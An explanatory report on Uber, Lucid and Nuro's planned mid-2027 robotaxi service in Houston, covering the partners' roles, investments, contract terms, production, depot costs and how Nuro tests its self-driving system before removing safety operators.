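# Uber's planned 2027 robotaxi launch in Houston with Lucid and Nuro

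## What was announced for Houston and what each company does

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, with no human driver on board once the service is fully running. Uber, the ride-hailing company, plans to offer robotaxi rides in Houston, Texas, starting in mid-2027. Its partner Lucid, a maker of luxury electric cars, builds the vehicle, and its other partner, Nuro, a self-driving company from Mountain View, California, supplies the system that drives it. The three companies announced their joint program in July 2025. Houston is planned as the program's second market, after the San Francisco Bay Area. As of early December 2026, the public could not yet ride in either market.

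Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced the Houston plan on 17 June 2026 in a press release, *Uber, Nuro, and Lucid to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027*. The companies said they expected to start service in mid-2027 and that riders would be able to book only through Uber. Nuro was already testing in the city around the clock, with a trained safety operator in the driver's seat of each car to watch the system and take over when needed.

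The launch in the first market, the Bay Area, has been delayed. In June the companies still expected to open there before the end of 2026, but on 24 November, as Gil (2026) reported in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, they gave the first quarter of 2027 instead. For Houston, Gil gives only "later in 2027", and Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, gives only 2027. Neither journalist reports a delay in Houston, and "later in 2027" could mean summer or December. The mid-2027 date therefore still rests on what the companies wrote in June. If the Bay Area service opens at the end of March, the companies will have about three months before a mid-2027 Houston launch, compared with at least about six under the June plan.

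### The division of work

Lucid assembles the Gravity, a large electric SUV, in Arizona, and the partners plan to add a midsize Lucid model later. Nuro supplies the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car, which it calls the Nuro Driver. The system senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Nuro also leads the testing needed to show that the system is ready. Uber provides the app and the riders, and it designs most of what passengers see and use in the cabin, including the personal settings, support and controls, but Nuro provides the on-screen view of what the car detects and is about to do.

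Uber's drivers normally supply their own cars. In Houston, Uber and its fleet partners, companies that own or service robotaxis on Uber's behalf, will own and operate the vehicles. Manufacturing Business Technology reported the same arrangement in its account of the original 2025 announcement, so the partners did not devise it for Texas. In June, Uber had not yet named its Houston fleet partner but promised details later, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber to Offer Robotaxis in Houston With Lucid and Nuro* (2026).

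Braking shows how the work is divided between Nuro's driving system and Lucid's car. According to Lucid, the driving system requests a rate of deceleration, and the car delivers it by blending hydraulic braking with regenerative braking, in which the electric drivetrain recovers energy as it slows the vehicle. Sensors report back how much braking force is available. In engineering terms, then, failure to detect a cyclist would be a problem with Nuro's system, while failure to brake as hard as that system requested would be a problem with Lucid's car.

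Uber once tried to develop self-driving technology itself. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Maxwell recounts that the car's safety operator was watching a television show on her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has since made more than a dozen deals with outside developers. The deal with Lucid and Nuro is among the largest.

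### What Level 4 means on a Houston street

Nuro builds its system for Level 4 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 4 the car does all the driving and handles its own failures, within stated conditions. Handling failures is the harder part, because if a sensor fails while a Gravity is carrying someone along Westheimer Road, the car must bring itself to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without relying on the passenger to take the wheel. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over, and Level 5 would remove the stated conditions.

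Those conditions make up the operational design domain: the places, times, weather and road types in which a driving system is designed to work. Nuro's California permit for driverless testing gives an idea of how such limits look on paper. It covers two counties, Santa Clara and San Mateo, at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, Electrek reports. (The regulator sets the limits of a permit and the designer sets the domain, but both use the same kind of terms.)

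Rain may well be the limit that Houston riders notice most. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, suspended service in Houston, other large Texas cities and Atlanta after floodwater stranded one of its cars. It later resumed in Houston, according to InnovationMap's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid plan to roll out robotaxi services in Houston*. A flooded underpass is outside any sensible operational design domain, but the car still has to recognize one before driving into it. An operator that doubts its cars can do so can only pull the fleet off the road when the forecast is bad.

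Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 Gravitys were being tested in San Francisco and Houston. Until November 2026, every one had a safety operator, a person who supervises a system the company does not yet trust to drive alone. That month the companies began driverless testing, in which cars drive on public roads without a safety operator but do not yet carry the public, in the Bay Area cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. They announced no driverless testing for Houston, where a Gravity on the road in late November still had someone behind the wheel.

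A remote assistant is a person outside the car who monitors it and helps it or its passengers when it runs into trouble. For example, if a stopped freight train blocks a street in Houston's East End and a Gravity is waiting behind it, the passenger may want to know how long the delay will last, even if the car is doing everything correctly. A remote assistant could speak to the passenger or confirm to the car that it should turn around.

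### A trip from request to drop-off

Nuro reported in May 2026 that selected Uber employees had begun ordering the cars through the Uber app in the Bay Area in April, with safety operators on board. Based on the parts of the ride the companies have described, a Houston trip would go roughly as follows.

Uber takes ride requests and sends the cars. Whoever runs the fleet, Uber or its partner, charges and cleans the cars and handles repairs. The Nuro Driver does the driving. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* describes pickup and drop-off as among the most technically demanding parts of autonomous ride-hailing, and lists them as a specific purpose of the employee rides. For a pickup, the car has to find a legal spot where the rider can get in safely, close to where the rider is waiting, which may be on the wrong side of the street.

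Lucid's vehicle has a raised structure on the roof, the "halo", which gives the sensors a clear view. It also holds LEDs that show status updates and the rider's initials, which help the rider find the right car (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*).

When the car is about to turn right and someone is on the crosswalk, the Nuro Driver detects the pedestrian, plans a stop and requests the deceleration, and Lucid's hardware stops the car. There is no driver to tell the passenger why the car has stopped. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes an image from Lucid in which the cabin screen shows the planned turn and a note that the car is waiting for pedestrians. The note is useful because a passenger looking out of a side window might not see the person in front of the car.

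If the note is not enough, the passenger can use controls in the cabin to contact support or ask the car to pull over. Uber designs the controls, but the Nuro Driver has to choose where to stop. The companies did not mention remote assistance in the June release, so it is unclear whether Uber, Nuro or a contractor will employ the people who answer calls for help and monitor the cars in Houston.

At the destination, the Nuro Driver looks for another place to stop, and Uber charges the fare. The car then goes to its next rider or returns to the depot, where the fleet operator takes charge of it again. This division of work does not determine who is legally responsible after a crash or traffic offense, which depends on state law.

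### Why the companies chose Houston

In the release, Uber, Nuro and Lucid cite Houston's size as the fourth-largest city in the United States, the diversity of trips people take there and its clear regulatory framework. They add that Nuro has had a presence in the city since 2019, has run Level 4 operations on its public roads, and has built relationships with its communities, policymakers and first responders. Andrew Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, said a large, complex metropolitan area is a good place to demonstrate that Nuro's system can generalize, meaning that it can drive in cities and conditions it hasn't encountered before.

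These reasons come from companies with a commercial interest in the launch, and some are stronger than others. The regulatory one is easy to check. Texas began enforcing a statewide authorization requirement for commercial driverless vehicles on 28 May 2026, about three weeks before the announcement. Companies can now look up what they have to do, though the requirements may still be hard to meet.

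Nuro's years in Houston also help, particularly with police and fire departments that have dealt with its vehicles before. They are weaker evidence about this car, because Nuro began testing the Gravity on public roads only in December 2025. Chapin's reason also implies a risk. Houston's differences from the Bay Area could show that the system generalizes or that it does not, and if it does not, the schedule leaves little time for a long second round of learning.

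The press release does not mention Waymo, a rival that had opened its own Houston service in February, though such omissions are normal. Waymo already carries passengers in the city, which is some evidence that robotaxis can work there and a reason for Uber not to wait.

### What the companies left out, and what they promised

In the release, the companies did not give the number of cars planned for Houston, the service area, the fares or the hours, and they did not mention the airports. An Uber spokesperson declined to tell reporters how many cars there would be and said more details would follow closer to launch, according to Insurance Journal.

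Some of the published figures are easy to misread. The release describes an engineering fleet of nearly 100 vehicles. These are test cars, which Nuro divides between California and Texas, though InnovationMap presents them as the cars of the coming service. The program's minimum of 35,000 vehicles is a worldwide total over several years, with no stated share for Houston. The phrase "24 hours a day, seven days a week" describes Nuro's testing, and it is unknown whether the rider service will run overnight.

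The companies also did not define "launch." Their release never uses the word "driverless," although the press wrote of driverless rides. As the release is worded, a mid-2027 launch could still have safety operators in the cars, or be open only to a limited group of riders in a few neighborhoods. Anyone who wants to hold the companies to the date would need to decide beforehand what counts as meeting it. The strictest reasonable test is whether a member of the public can hail and pay for a ride in Houston with nobody in the driver's seat.

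The firm parts of the plan were fairly modest in June. Nuro was testing in Houston. Uber had signed a multiyear lease on a depot, though it didn't expect construction to begin until early 2027. The partners had agreed that the cars would run exclusively on Uber's network and that Uber and its fleet partners would own them. Uber had also committed to buying vehicles from Lucid, but that commitment is global, and Uber could meet it without sending any cars to Houston by next summer.

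The 2027 launch date is an expectation. The release closes with a forward-looking statement, a legal notice that listed American companies use to identify predictions. It specifically covers the Houston service and its timing. In it, the companies list what could change the outcome: the pace of technology development, testing and validation, operational outcomes, and regulatory developments. Such notices are routine, so this one is not evidence that the companies have private doubts.

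The partners accept no obligation to update the statement except where the law requires it, so the lack of a correction doesn't mean mid-2027 still holds. In the same release, the companies also expected to open in the Bay Area in 2026, and that expectation lasted five months.

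## Paying for, building and servicing the cars

Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid and has committed close to $500 million to Nuro. The Lucid figure is firmer because Uber paid Lucid in cash for shares, and the amounts appear in Lucid's filings with the US markets regulator. The Nuro figure comes from unnamed sources, and Uber owes part of it only if Nuro reaches certain targets.

### The investment in Lucid

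Uber agreed in July 2025 to buy $300 million of new Lucid shares, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice American companies file about major events. Lucid planned to use the money for general purposes and to design and build a robotaxi version of the Gravity. Bloomberg reported that part of it would pay to upgrade the assembly line so that Lucid could install Nuro's hardware there.

In April 2026 Uber agreed to invest another $200 million in Lucid. According to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it bought 24,038,462 shares, which works out at $8.32 each. Uber then held nearly 37.8 million shares, or 11.5% of the company, according to Ashraf's *LCID Stock Pops After Hours As Uber Loads Up On More Shares* (2026).

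Uber's investment in Lucid has done badly so far. BamSEC's *Material Contracts*, a page in a database of company filings, gives a Lucid share price of $4.16 on 6 October 2026, half of what Uber paid in April. At that price, Uber's holding was worth about $157 million. Uber agreed to hold each block of shares for 18 months, so it can't sell the ones it bought in April until about October 2027. But Uber invested mainly to get a custom vehicle and a supplier, so the paper loss probably matters less to it than whether Lucid can deliver the cars.

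### The commitment to Nuro

Uber's commitment to Nuro totals close to $500 million and has three parts, Roy reported for Reuters in June 2026 in *Uber's commitment to self-driving startup Nuro is close to $500 million*. Uber took part in a $203 million funding round that valued Nuro at $6 billion. It later made a second, unannounced investment, significantly larger than its first. It also agreed to pay more as Nuro reached development and commercial milestones.

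The $203 million covers the whole round, not just Uber's share, and Roy's sources did not say how large each part was. Uber and Nuro declined to comment.

Nuro had met the first few milestones on time by June, one source told Roy, and Uber had released some of the money. The rest depended on driverless testing later in 2026, carrying passengers in driverless cars by the end of the year, and expanding the service in 2027. Moon (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, that Nuro had begun driverless testing. The passenger target looks harder to meet on time, because on 25 November AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, still listed employee rides in the driverless cars as a later step. If employees count as passengers, Nuro could still meet the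 target in December. The companies have not disclosed the terms, so it is unclear whether a late milestone would reduce Nuro's payment or only delay it.

Such payments limit Uber's losses if the technology disappoints. According to The Next Web's *Uber’s bet on Nuro is bigger than it let on* (2026), they suggest that Uber believes in Nuro but wants proof before it pays in full. The payments also give Nuro a strong reason to keep to the timetable, because it needs the cash while it tries to show that its system works at commercial scale.

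The drawback of paying Nuro to remove the safety operator is that Nuro might earn the payment with a few cars on quiet suburban streets in dry weather, which would be little evidence that the cars can handle the rest of Houston. Uber is well placed to notice this, since Capital Brief reported in 2025 that Uber would take a seat on Nuro's board, but Uber also wants an early launch. The cost of a serious crash should discourage both companies from removing the operator too early, since it would be far larger than any single milestone payment.

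### How 20,000 cars became 35,000

The July 2025 contract required Uber and its fleet partners to buy at least 20,000 Gravitys over the six years after production started. It divided them into two batches of 10,000 and allowed Uber to count certain other purchases toward the second batch.

In March 2026, AAP reported Lucid's statement that the companies were finalizing a deal for its midsize model, similar in scale to the Gravity deal. Uber signed the midsize deal in April and committed to at least 25,000 robotaxis. Lucid gives the new total, including the original 20,000, as 35,000 rather than 45,000 because of the provision for counting other purchases.

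Subtracting the 25,000 midsize cars leaves a minimum of 10,000 Gravitys, half the earlier minimum, although the total commitment rose by 15,000 vehicles.

Only the Gravitys would be available for a 2027 launch, because Lucid aims to start building the robotaxi version of its midsize model in late 2028, more than a year after the first Houston rides are due. The later switch to the midsize model is mostly about cost. Lucid plans a starting price below $50,000 for that car, according to the April announcement, republished in full by O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised Lucid on the deal. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said there that the midsize model offered a clearer path to making money on each vehicle.

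The companies speak of "dozens" of markets. If that meant 36, an even split of 35,000 cars would put about 970 in each market, or about 280 counting only the 10,000 Gravitys. These averages are not forecasts for Houston. Uber has no reason to divide the fleet evenly and has years to buy the cars, and a new service normally starts with far fewer cars than it eventually runs.

### What binds Uber to buy, and what could release it

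Uber and its fleet partners have to buy the minimum number of cars only if Lucid keeps making the ordinary Gravity, meets quality thresholds and fills orders on time.

Lucid published the contract with many passages blacked out, but several ways out are visible:

- Lucid may stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it chooses, and may then stop making the robotaxi version as well. If it cannot extend production long enough for Uber to reach the minimum, the minimum lapses.
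- Either company may end the contract if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it in time, goes bankrupt or ceases business.
- Uber may lower the minimum under two further conditions, both of which are blacked out.

The readable text doesn't explicitly release Uber if Nuro's driving system isn't ready. That would be a strange risk for Uber to accept, since a Gravity with unused sensors is an expensive way to carry passengers, so one of the hidden conditions may well cover that case.

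If the companies dispute the minimum, they must go to arbitration, where the arbitrator may award money but not order either side to act. Lucid could perhaps win damages from Uber but could not force it to take the cars. The escape clauses would protect Uber's money but would not get it any vehicles for a mid-2027 opening in Houston.

### From prototype to production car

Lucid must take the robotaxi through several stages before building it in volume. The earliest prototypes are called alpha vehicles in the contract. The beta vehicles that follow have the intended design and the self-driving hardware, so engineers can use them to test nearly every feature of the final car. Lucid had delivered all the test vehicles by February 2026, according to an announcement republished by O'Melveny.

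The next stage is production validation, in which a carmaker checks that its factory can repeatedly build the design to the same standard. Lucid was building the first validation cars in Arizona in June 2026. MBTmag's *Lucid, Uber, Nuro to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027* reports that the companies would also use these cars for safety testing and homologation, which means showing that a vehicle meets the legal standards for sale.

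In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the contract makes Lucid responsible for certification. Lucid must confirm that each vehicle meets the safety standards in force on the day it was built, and it must obtain any permits needed for a human to drive the car on public roads. Nuro alone must show that the car meets the requirements for self-driving, and Uber or Nuro must obtain the permits for driverless operation. A certified Gravity could therefore leave the factory on time but still need a human driver to carry passengers in Houston.

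The contract has a procedure for tracing problems that arise where Nuro's driving system and Lucid's vehicle meet. An example would be a car that brakes late only when Nuro's software is installed. The companies share responsibility for the repair in proportion to their fault. Lucid alone decides whether to order a recall, and it pays for the recall work.

Series production comes last. In 2025, Lucid aimed to start it in late 2026, but promised Uber only that it would make commercially reasonable efforts to meet that date. On 25 November 2026, AiSeek still listed vehicle production as one of the steps remaining before the Bay Area opening.

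The existing test cars probably cannot stand in for production cars. Under the contract, Uber may not let any outsider except Nuro use an alpha or beta vehicle. Part of that clause is blacked out, so there may be exceptions, but as it reads, a paying rider in Houston would need a later car. If Lucid has not started series production by early spring 2027, the mid-2027 launch date will be in trouble even if Nuro's software is ready.

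### Lucid's output and cash

Lucid built 2,954 cars and delivered 3,806 in the third quarter of 2026 (Dnistran, 2026, *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*). Production fell 38% from the previous quarter, mainly because Lucid had cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory in June and was trying to sell cars it had already built.

Even at the reduced third-quarter rate, the factory builds about 32 cars a day. A hypothetical opening fleet of 200 robotaxis would equal about six days of output, and 10,000 Gravitys spread evenly over six years would use about 14% of output. Robotaxis take more work than ordinary cars, but factory capacity is unlikely to delay the Houston launch.

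Lucid's finances are a bigger worry. Third-quarter revenue was $350 million, about 12% below what analysts expected, and the adjusted loss was $2.30 per share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). In its results announcement, Lucid (2026) stressed that it had used 30% less cash than in the second quarter. Dobler (2026) reported in *Lucid erhält 1,75 Mrd. Dollar mehr Kredit vom Saudi-Fonds PIF* that the company was still using almost three times its revenue. That comes to roughly $1 billion in three months.

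Lucid depends on funding from its majority owner, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In November the fund added $1.75 billion to a loan that Lucid can draw on as needed. Including this, Lucid has $3.75 billion available, which it expects to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At a spending rate of roughly $1 billion a quarter, the money would run out around September 2027, so Lucid's forecast probably depends on some further savings.

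A mid-2027 launch falls just within that period, so Lucid could be seeking more funding around the time the Houston service opens. The fund's willingness to keep paying is a better reason than Lucid's car sales to expect the company to survive through mid-2027. The fund's loan facility for Lucid grew from $750 million in 2024 to about $2 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in April 2026, before the latest increase. In April, an affiliate of the fund also agreed to buy $550 million of Lucid's preferred stock, and the lender dropped a requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of cash and credit available.

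Lucid's chief executive also said the company hadn't known where its own cars were (Dent, 2026), an awkward admission for a supplier whose contract depends on filling orders on time. The robotaxi program is still a priority for management. In August, Lucid (2026) named it among the company's four main priorities, together with a $1.4 billion plan to improve cash flow.

### The Houston depot and charging site

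A robotaxi has no driver to look after it, so someone else has to charge, clean and check it. Uber has leased a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston for this work and plans to equip it with 40 chargers and 15 maintenance bays. Axios' *Why Uber is spending big on robotaxi depots and charging infrastructure* (2026) reports that Uber is also planning a separate charging "pitstop".

The second site should reduce deadhead miles, the trade's term for miles driven without a passenger, because a car with a low battery could charge at whichever site was closer. Uber chooses locations using an in-house map, built from anonymized trip data, that shows where people get in and out and where drivers spend their time. The executive in charge of the sites told Axios that the company would bear the consequences of a badly placed depot for the next 10 to 20 years.

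When a car comes in, a worker has to plug it in, look for spills and forgotten phones, and wipe the sensors. Mechanics handle tires, brakes and minor damage. Under Lucid's standard terms, only its own service centers and shops it has authorized can do warranty repairs, so the depot will need authorization or some cars will have to go elsewhere. Lucid and Uber have a separate agreement on servicing.

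The cars will also need sensor calibration, which Uber did not mention in its description of the depot. Technicians measure exactly where each camera, radar and lidar points so that the driving system can combine their readings. A sensor misaligned by one degree places an object 50 meters away almost 90 centimeters to one side, enough for the system to misjudge a cyclist's position in a lane. A minor collision in a parking lot or a replaced bumper could require recalibration, and the car can't carry paying passengers until that is done.

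As a rough guess, the depot's 40 chargers could support about 240 cars if each car needed an hour of charging and most charged during a six-hour lull at night. Charging at other times and at the pitstop would raise the number.

Construction of the depot should begin in early 2027, according to TTNews' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo*, which gives no opening date. If work started in February, the builders would have about five months to install the chargers, connect the power and pass inspections before the end of June. That is possible for an existing building, though connecting 40 fast chargers to the grid can take longer than the building work.

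A late depot would not necessarily stop a small launch. Nuro already runs test cars in Houston around the clock, so it must have somewhere to charge and service them, and Uber could launch with a few cars from there. Running hundreds from there would be much harder.

Uber has not yet named its fleet partner in Houston, which will need time to hire and train depot staff. If Uber still has not named one by spring, a full-scale opening by mid-2027 will look doubtful. Uber holds the depot's lease, so it could replace a poor partner without losing the building. Uber executives also argue that investing in depots will lower the cost per mile, because an outside owner would charge a margin.

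This is a large change for Uber, which built its business on other people's cars. In February 2026 it set aside $100 million for charging hubs at depots in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Dallas, with more cities to follow. Uber's robotaxi plans as a whole could cost up to $10 billion over several years if its partners reach their milestones, according to a Financial Times tally cited by Axios.

### What one car would have to earn

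**Illustration 2: the daily cost of a Gravity.** The Financial Times estimated that 20,000 Gravitys with Nuro's sensors would cost about $2 billion, according to Capital Brief, or $100,000 per car. The actual price is confidential. Everything else here is an assumption, chosen to show how the sum works:

- The car lasts five years and is then worth nothing, so it costs about $55 a day. Interest on the purchase is left out.
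- Insurance, cleaning, depot space and remote assistance cost $85 a day, whether or not anyone rides.
- Each paid trip involves ten miles of driving, including the empty miles, at 20 cents a mile for electricity, tires and wear. That makes $2 a trip.
- The car's owner keeps $12 of each fare after Uber, Nuro and the tax authorities have taken their shares.

The fixed costs are $140 a day. The owner receives $12 per trip, less $2 in driving costs, which leaves $10 to cover the fixed costs. The car therefore breaks even at 14 paid trips a day (140 ÷ 10).

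| Paid trips per day | Cost per trip | Daily result for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $9 | $60 profit |
| 14 | $12 | breaks even |
| 10 | $16 | $40 loss |
| 7 | $22 | $70 loss |

The cost per trip rises quickly as utilization falls, because a robotaxi costs nearly as much idle as it does working. Drivers who use their own cars can go home when demand is low, at no cost to Uber, but if Uber or its fleet partner owns the cars, the owner has to pay for those idle hours.

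Days off the road also raise the number of daily trips the car needs to break even. If floods and repairs kept it in the depot one day in five, it would need about 18 trips on each remaining day. Lower fares would have a larger effect. If competition cut the owner's share from $12 to $9, the car would need 20 trips a day.

Using the cheaper midsize robotaxi would lower the break-even point only from 14 trips to about 12, because the other daily costs would stay the same. This assumes the vehicle would cost $70,000, based on its planned starting price of just under $50,000 plus a guess of $20,000 for sensors and other changes.

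The five-year life may be optimistic. At 14 trips a day, the car would cover about 140 miles daily, or about 255,000 miles in five years. Under Lucid's standard consumer warranty for 2026 models, basic coverage ends at 50,000 miles, which this car would reach in about one year, and battery coverage ends at 100,000, which it would reach in about two. Lucid and Uber have changed those terms for the robotaxis, but the changes are confidential. If the cars lasted only three years, each would need about 18 paid trips a day to break even.

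## Testing the driving system until no safety operator is needed

Nuro can remove the safety operator from a Lucid Gravity in Houston once it has good evidence that the car can handle the situations the operator was there for. Some of that evidence will come from the Bay Area, where Nuro began driving without operators in November 2026. The rest has to come from Houston, because Silicon Valley has much less rain and few roads like Houston's freeway feeders.

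### How the Nuro Driver works

The Gravity carries cameras, radar and solid-state lidar, which scans without a large spinning unit. According to eMove360's *Lucid, Nuro and Uber unveil global robotaxi, announce autonomous on-road testing*, the sensors are in the body and roof halo and together cover all the way around the car. Each type of sensor has different weaknesses. A camera can read a traffic light but has trouble with glare. Lidar measures distance accurately in the dark, but heavy rain scatters its light. Radar works better in rain and measures an object's speed, but gives only a rough outline of the object.

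Tilo Schwarz of Nuro said in an interview with Dickmann (2026) that Nuro uses all three by default and would drop one only if the company could prove that it added nothing to safety in a particular operational design domain. NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll* says that Nuro also planned microphones to pick up sirens and a system to clean dirt off the sensors.

Sriram and Roy (2026) report in *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year* that the software runs on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. Nvidia also supplies the lowest layers of software, including the drivers that connect the computer to its devices, and Nuro writes everything above them. Nuro combines live sensor data with an inexpensive premade map to work out where the car is. The live data matters when a road crew has moved a lane since the map was made.

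The core of the system is an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns from examples to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Such a model can handle situations for which nobody could write enough rules. Schwarz gives the example of a police officer waving at traffic, who may use any of countless gestures. But it is hard to tell why an end-to-end model did something, and harder to prove that it will never do something else.

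Nuro uses a hybrid approach in which its model also lists the objects around the car, with their types and movements. Engineers can compare this list with what was really on the street and use it to enforce safety limits. Those limits work only for objects on the list, so if the model misses a cyclist, a rule about keeping clear of cyclists won't apply to that cyclist.

Nuro also has a backup autonomy stack, a second set of driving software that runs in parallel with the first. How much protection it gives depends on how independent it is from the first, since two programs that rely on the same blinded camera could both miss a cyclist.

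### From a decision to the brakes

Suppose a Gravity is traveling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second) when a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk 45 meters ahead. To stop in that distance, the car must decelerate at about 2 meters per second squared (the speed squared divided by twice the distance), which is fairly gentle. The Nuro Driver sends Lucid's vehicle a request for that deceleration.

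Nuro doesn't have to manage the split between regenerative and hydraulic braking, which can differ from one stop to the next because a full battery can't absorb much recovered energy. Schwarz describes the interface between the driving system and the vehicle as compact, covering steering, braking and acceleration, plus some status and safety signals. The compact interface is partly why Nuro can move its software from one vehicle to another.

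If an ordinary car loses brake assistance, the driver can press harder on the pedal, but a robotaxi has no driver to do that. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) therefore describes a braking path that keeps working after a component fails, with duplicate sensors for brake pressure and position. The steering also has duplicate sensors. Lucid tests the real control hardware against a simulated car, then drives the vehicle on closed courses and puts the systems through repeated cycles of extreme temperature.

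### What each stage of testing can show

Nuro builds its simulations from recorded drives and adds simulated road users that react to the car. Engineers can rerun one left turn thousands of times with changes that would be reckless on a real street, such as having the pedestrian arrive a little later or switching off the lidar. Simulation is also the only practical way to study large numbers of near-crashes, which are too rare and dangerous to collect on real roads.

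Simulation is limited because the simulator contains only what engineers put into it. If the simulated rain scatters laser light less than a Houston downpour does, the car could pass every simulated test and still fail in real rain. Schwarz accepts that simulation alone can't establish that the car is safe.

Nuro opened a closed course in Las Vegas in 2021, where it tests with real tires, sensors and braking distances. According to Nuro (2025), staff there stage pedestrians stepping out from hidden spots at night, erratic cyclists, construction zones and dead traffic signals. They can also disable a part of the car and watch how it stops. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Gravity drove on this course without a safety operator before it did so in public. In some of those tests, another road user failed to yield.

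A closed course can test the system only against surprises that its staff think of. Las Vegas is also a poor place to prepare for Houston's weather because it gets about four inches of rain in a normal year, while Houston gets about 50.

On public roads, the surprises come from other people. Nuro divides the operational design domain into types of situation, such as merging or yielding. Schwarz said the list should be complete before road testing begins, so that the car meets new examples of familiar types but never a new type. If test cars in Houston keep encountering situations that fit none of Nuro's categories, they aren't ready to drive alone.

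The safety operator makes this stage of testing safer but its results harder to interpret. When an operator takes over, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done next. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Operators may also take over too often if they are nervous or react too late if they are bored.

Road miles also add up slowly. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of accident, the true rate of that accident could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at 95% confidence. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show from mileage alone that its system is no deadlier. That would take 100 test cars about 45 years at 150 miles a day each, so every developer has to combine road miles with simulation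 and track tests.

Rides with employees as passengers show whether the car picks people up in sensible places and whether its braking makes them feel sick. In the April rides, a safety operator was still in the front seat and could deal with a door left open or a confused passenger. Employees are also easier to please than ordinary customers, because they know what the car is supposed to do and most would like it to succeed.

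Driverless testing is the first stage on public roads with nobody in the car to correct a mistake. If a Gravity gets stuck in an intersection with an operator on board, the operator can drive it away after a short delay. Without an operator, it may block traffic until a remote assistant or a recovery crew deals with it. Driverless testing therefore covers the remote staff and their procedures as well as the software.

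Nuro puts each driverless release through 40 categories of validation before allowing it on public roads. Any later change needs a risk assessment and more testing, and a safety committee reviews the results. These rules slow expansion because software cleared for quiet streets in Palo Alto isn't automatically cleared for Houston.

The rarest problems appear in public service, because the company no longer chooses the trips. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips would probably not appear during employee testing, but a fleet of 200 robotaxis making 14 trips a day each would encounter it about every five weeks.

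### The Bay Area timeline and the delay

The first test cars arrived in September 2025, and people drove them at first, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Chowdhry reported in *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (2026) that autonomous driving on public roads began in December, with a safety operator in each car.

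The employee rides followed four months later. Nuro announced them on 13 April 2026 in *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment*, and Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* dates their start to one week earlier. Nuro and its partners announced driverless testing more than seven months later, on 24 November.

These tests are now limited to the adjoining cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and the companies plan to expand them to other parts of the Bay Area in 2027. Nuro has its headquarters in Mountain View, so it began on streets its engineers know well. That was sensible, but it makes the milestone weaker evidence of how the cars would drive in unfamiliar places. Maxwell reports that employees are due to take the first rides without an operator in the coming months, followed by the public in the first quarter of 2027.

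Neither Maxwell nor GeekRadar gives a reason for moving the public launch out of 2026. According to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, Nuro had California's permission for driverless testing in April. It began testing about seven months later, so a lack of permission did not cause that delay. Only five weeks of the year then remained, too few for employee rides and a careful public opening.

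The delay most likely happened because Nuro needed longer than planned to be sure the system was ready. Slow vehicle production could also have contributed, since Lucid had not finished preparing the cars meant for the public. If the software was the problem, the extra months probably helped prepare it for Houston too, because both cities use the same driving system, but a production delay would not have helped.

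### What the published safety figures show

Nuro reports more than 2 million autonomous miles with zero at-fault incidents. The figure covers the whole company, which has put its system on nine kinds of vehicle, so it doesn't show how safely the Lucid Gravity drives.

By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record over 2 million miles is compatible with as many as 1.5 at-fault incidents per million miles, or one about every 670,000 miles. The hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in about six weeks. Counting only at-fault incidents also leaves out some problems. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, the other driver will often get the blame.

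The November accounts from GeekRadar, Maxwell and AiSeek give no mileage, crash count or disengagement rate (how often the driving system hands control to the human or the human takes it) for the Gravity. AiSeek notes the lack of a fleet size, trip count or distance for the driverless tests. Readers can't tell from these reports whether Nuro has two cars driving without operators or 50.

California's regulators collect information from companies that test there, so better figures may come from them, but the Gravity's results could be hard to separate from those of Nuro's self-driving Toyota Priuses. Nuro's *Request for Exemption From the Commercial Registration Requirement for Drivered Pilot Program* (2026) told the state that both vehicles would follow the same safety protocols and that the company's reports would cover them on the same basis.

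Even a good disengagement rate could be misleading. Nuro could improve its rate by choosing easier roads, and a company that tests in thunderstorms will look worse than one that tests only in clear weather. For Houston, the most useful figures would be the number of miles driven there without an operator and how often a car stopped and couldn't continue without help.

### Nuro's earlier work in Houston

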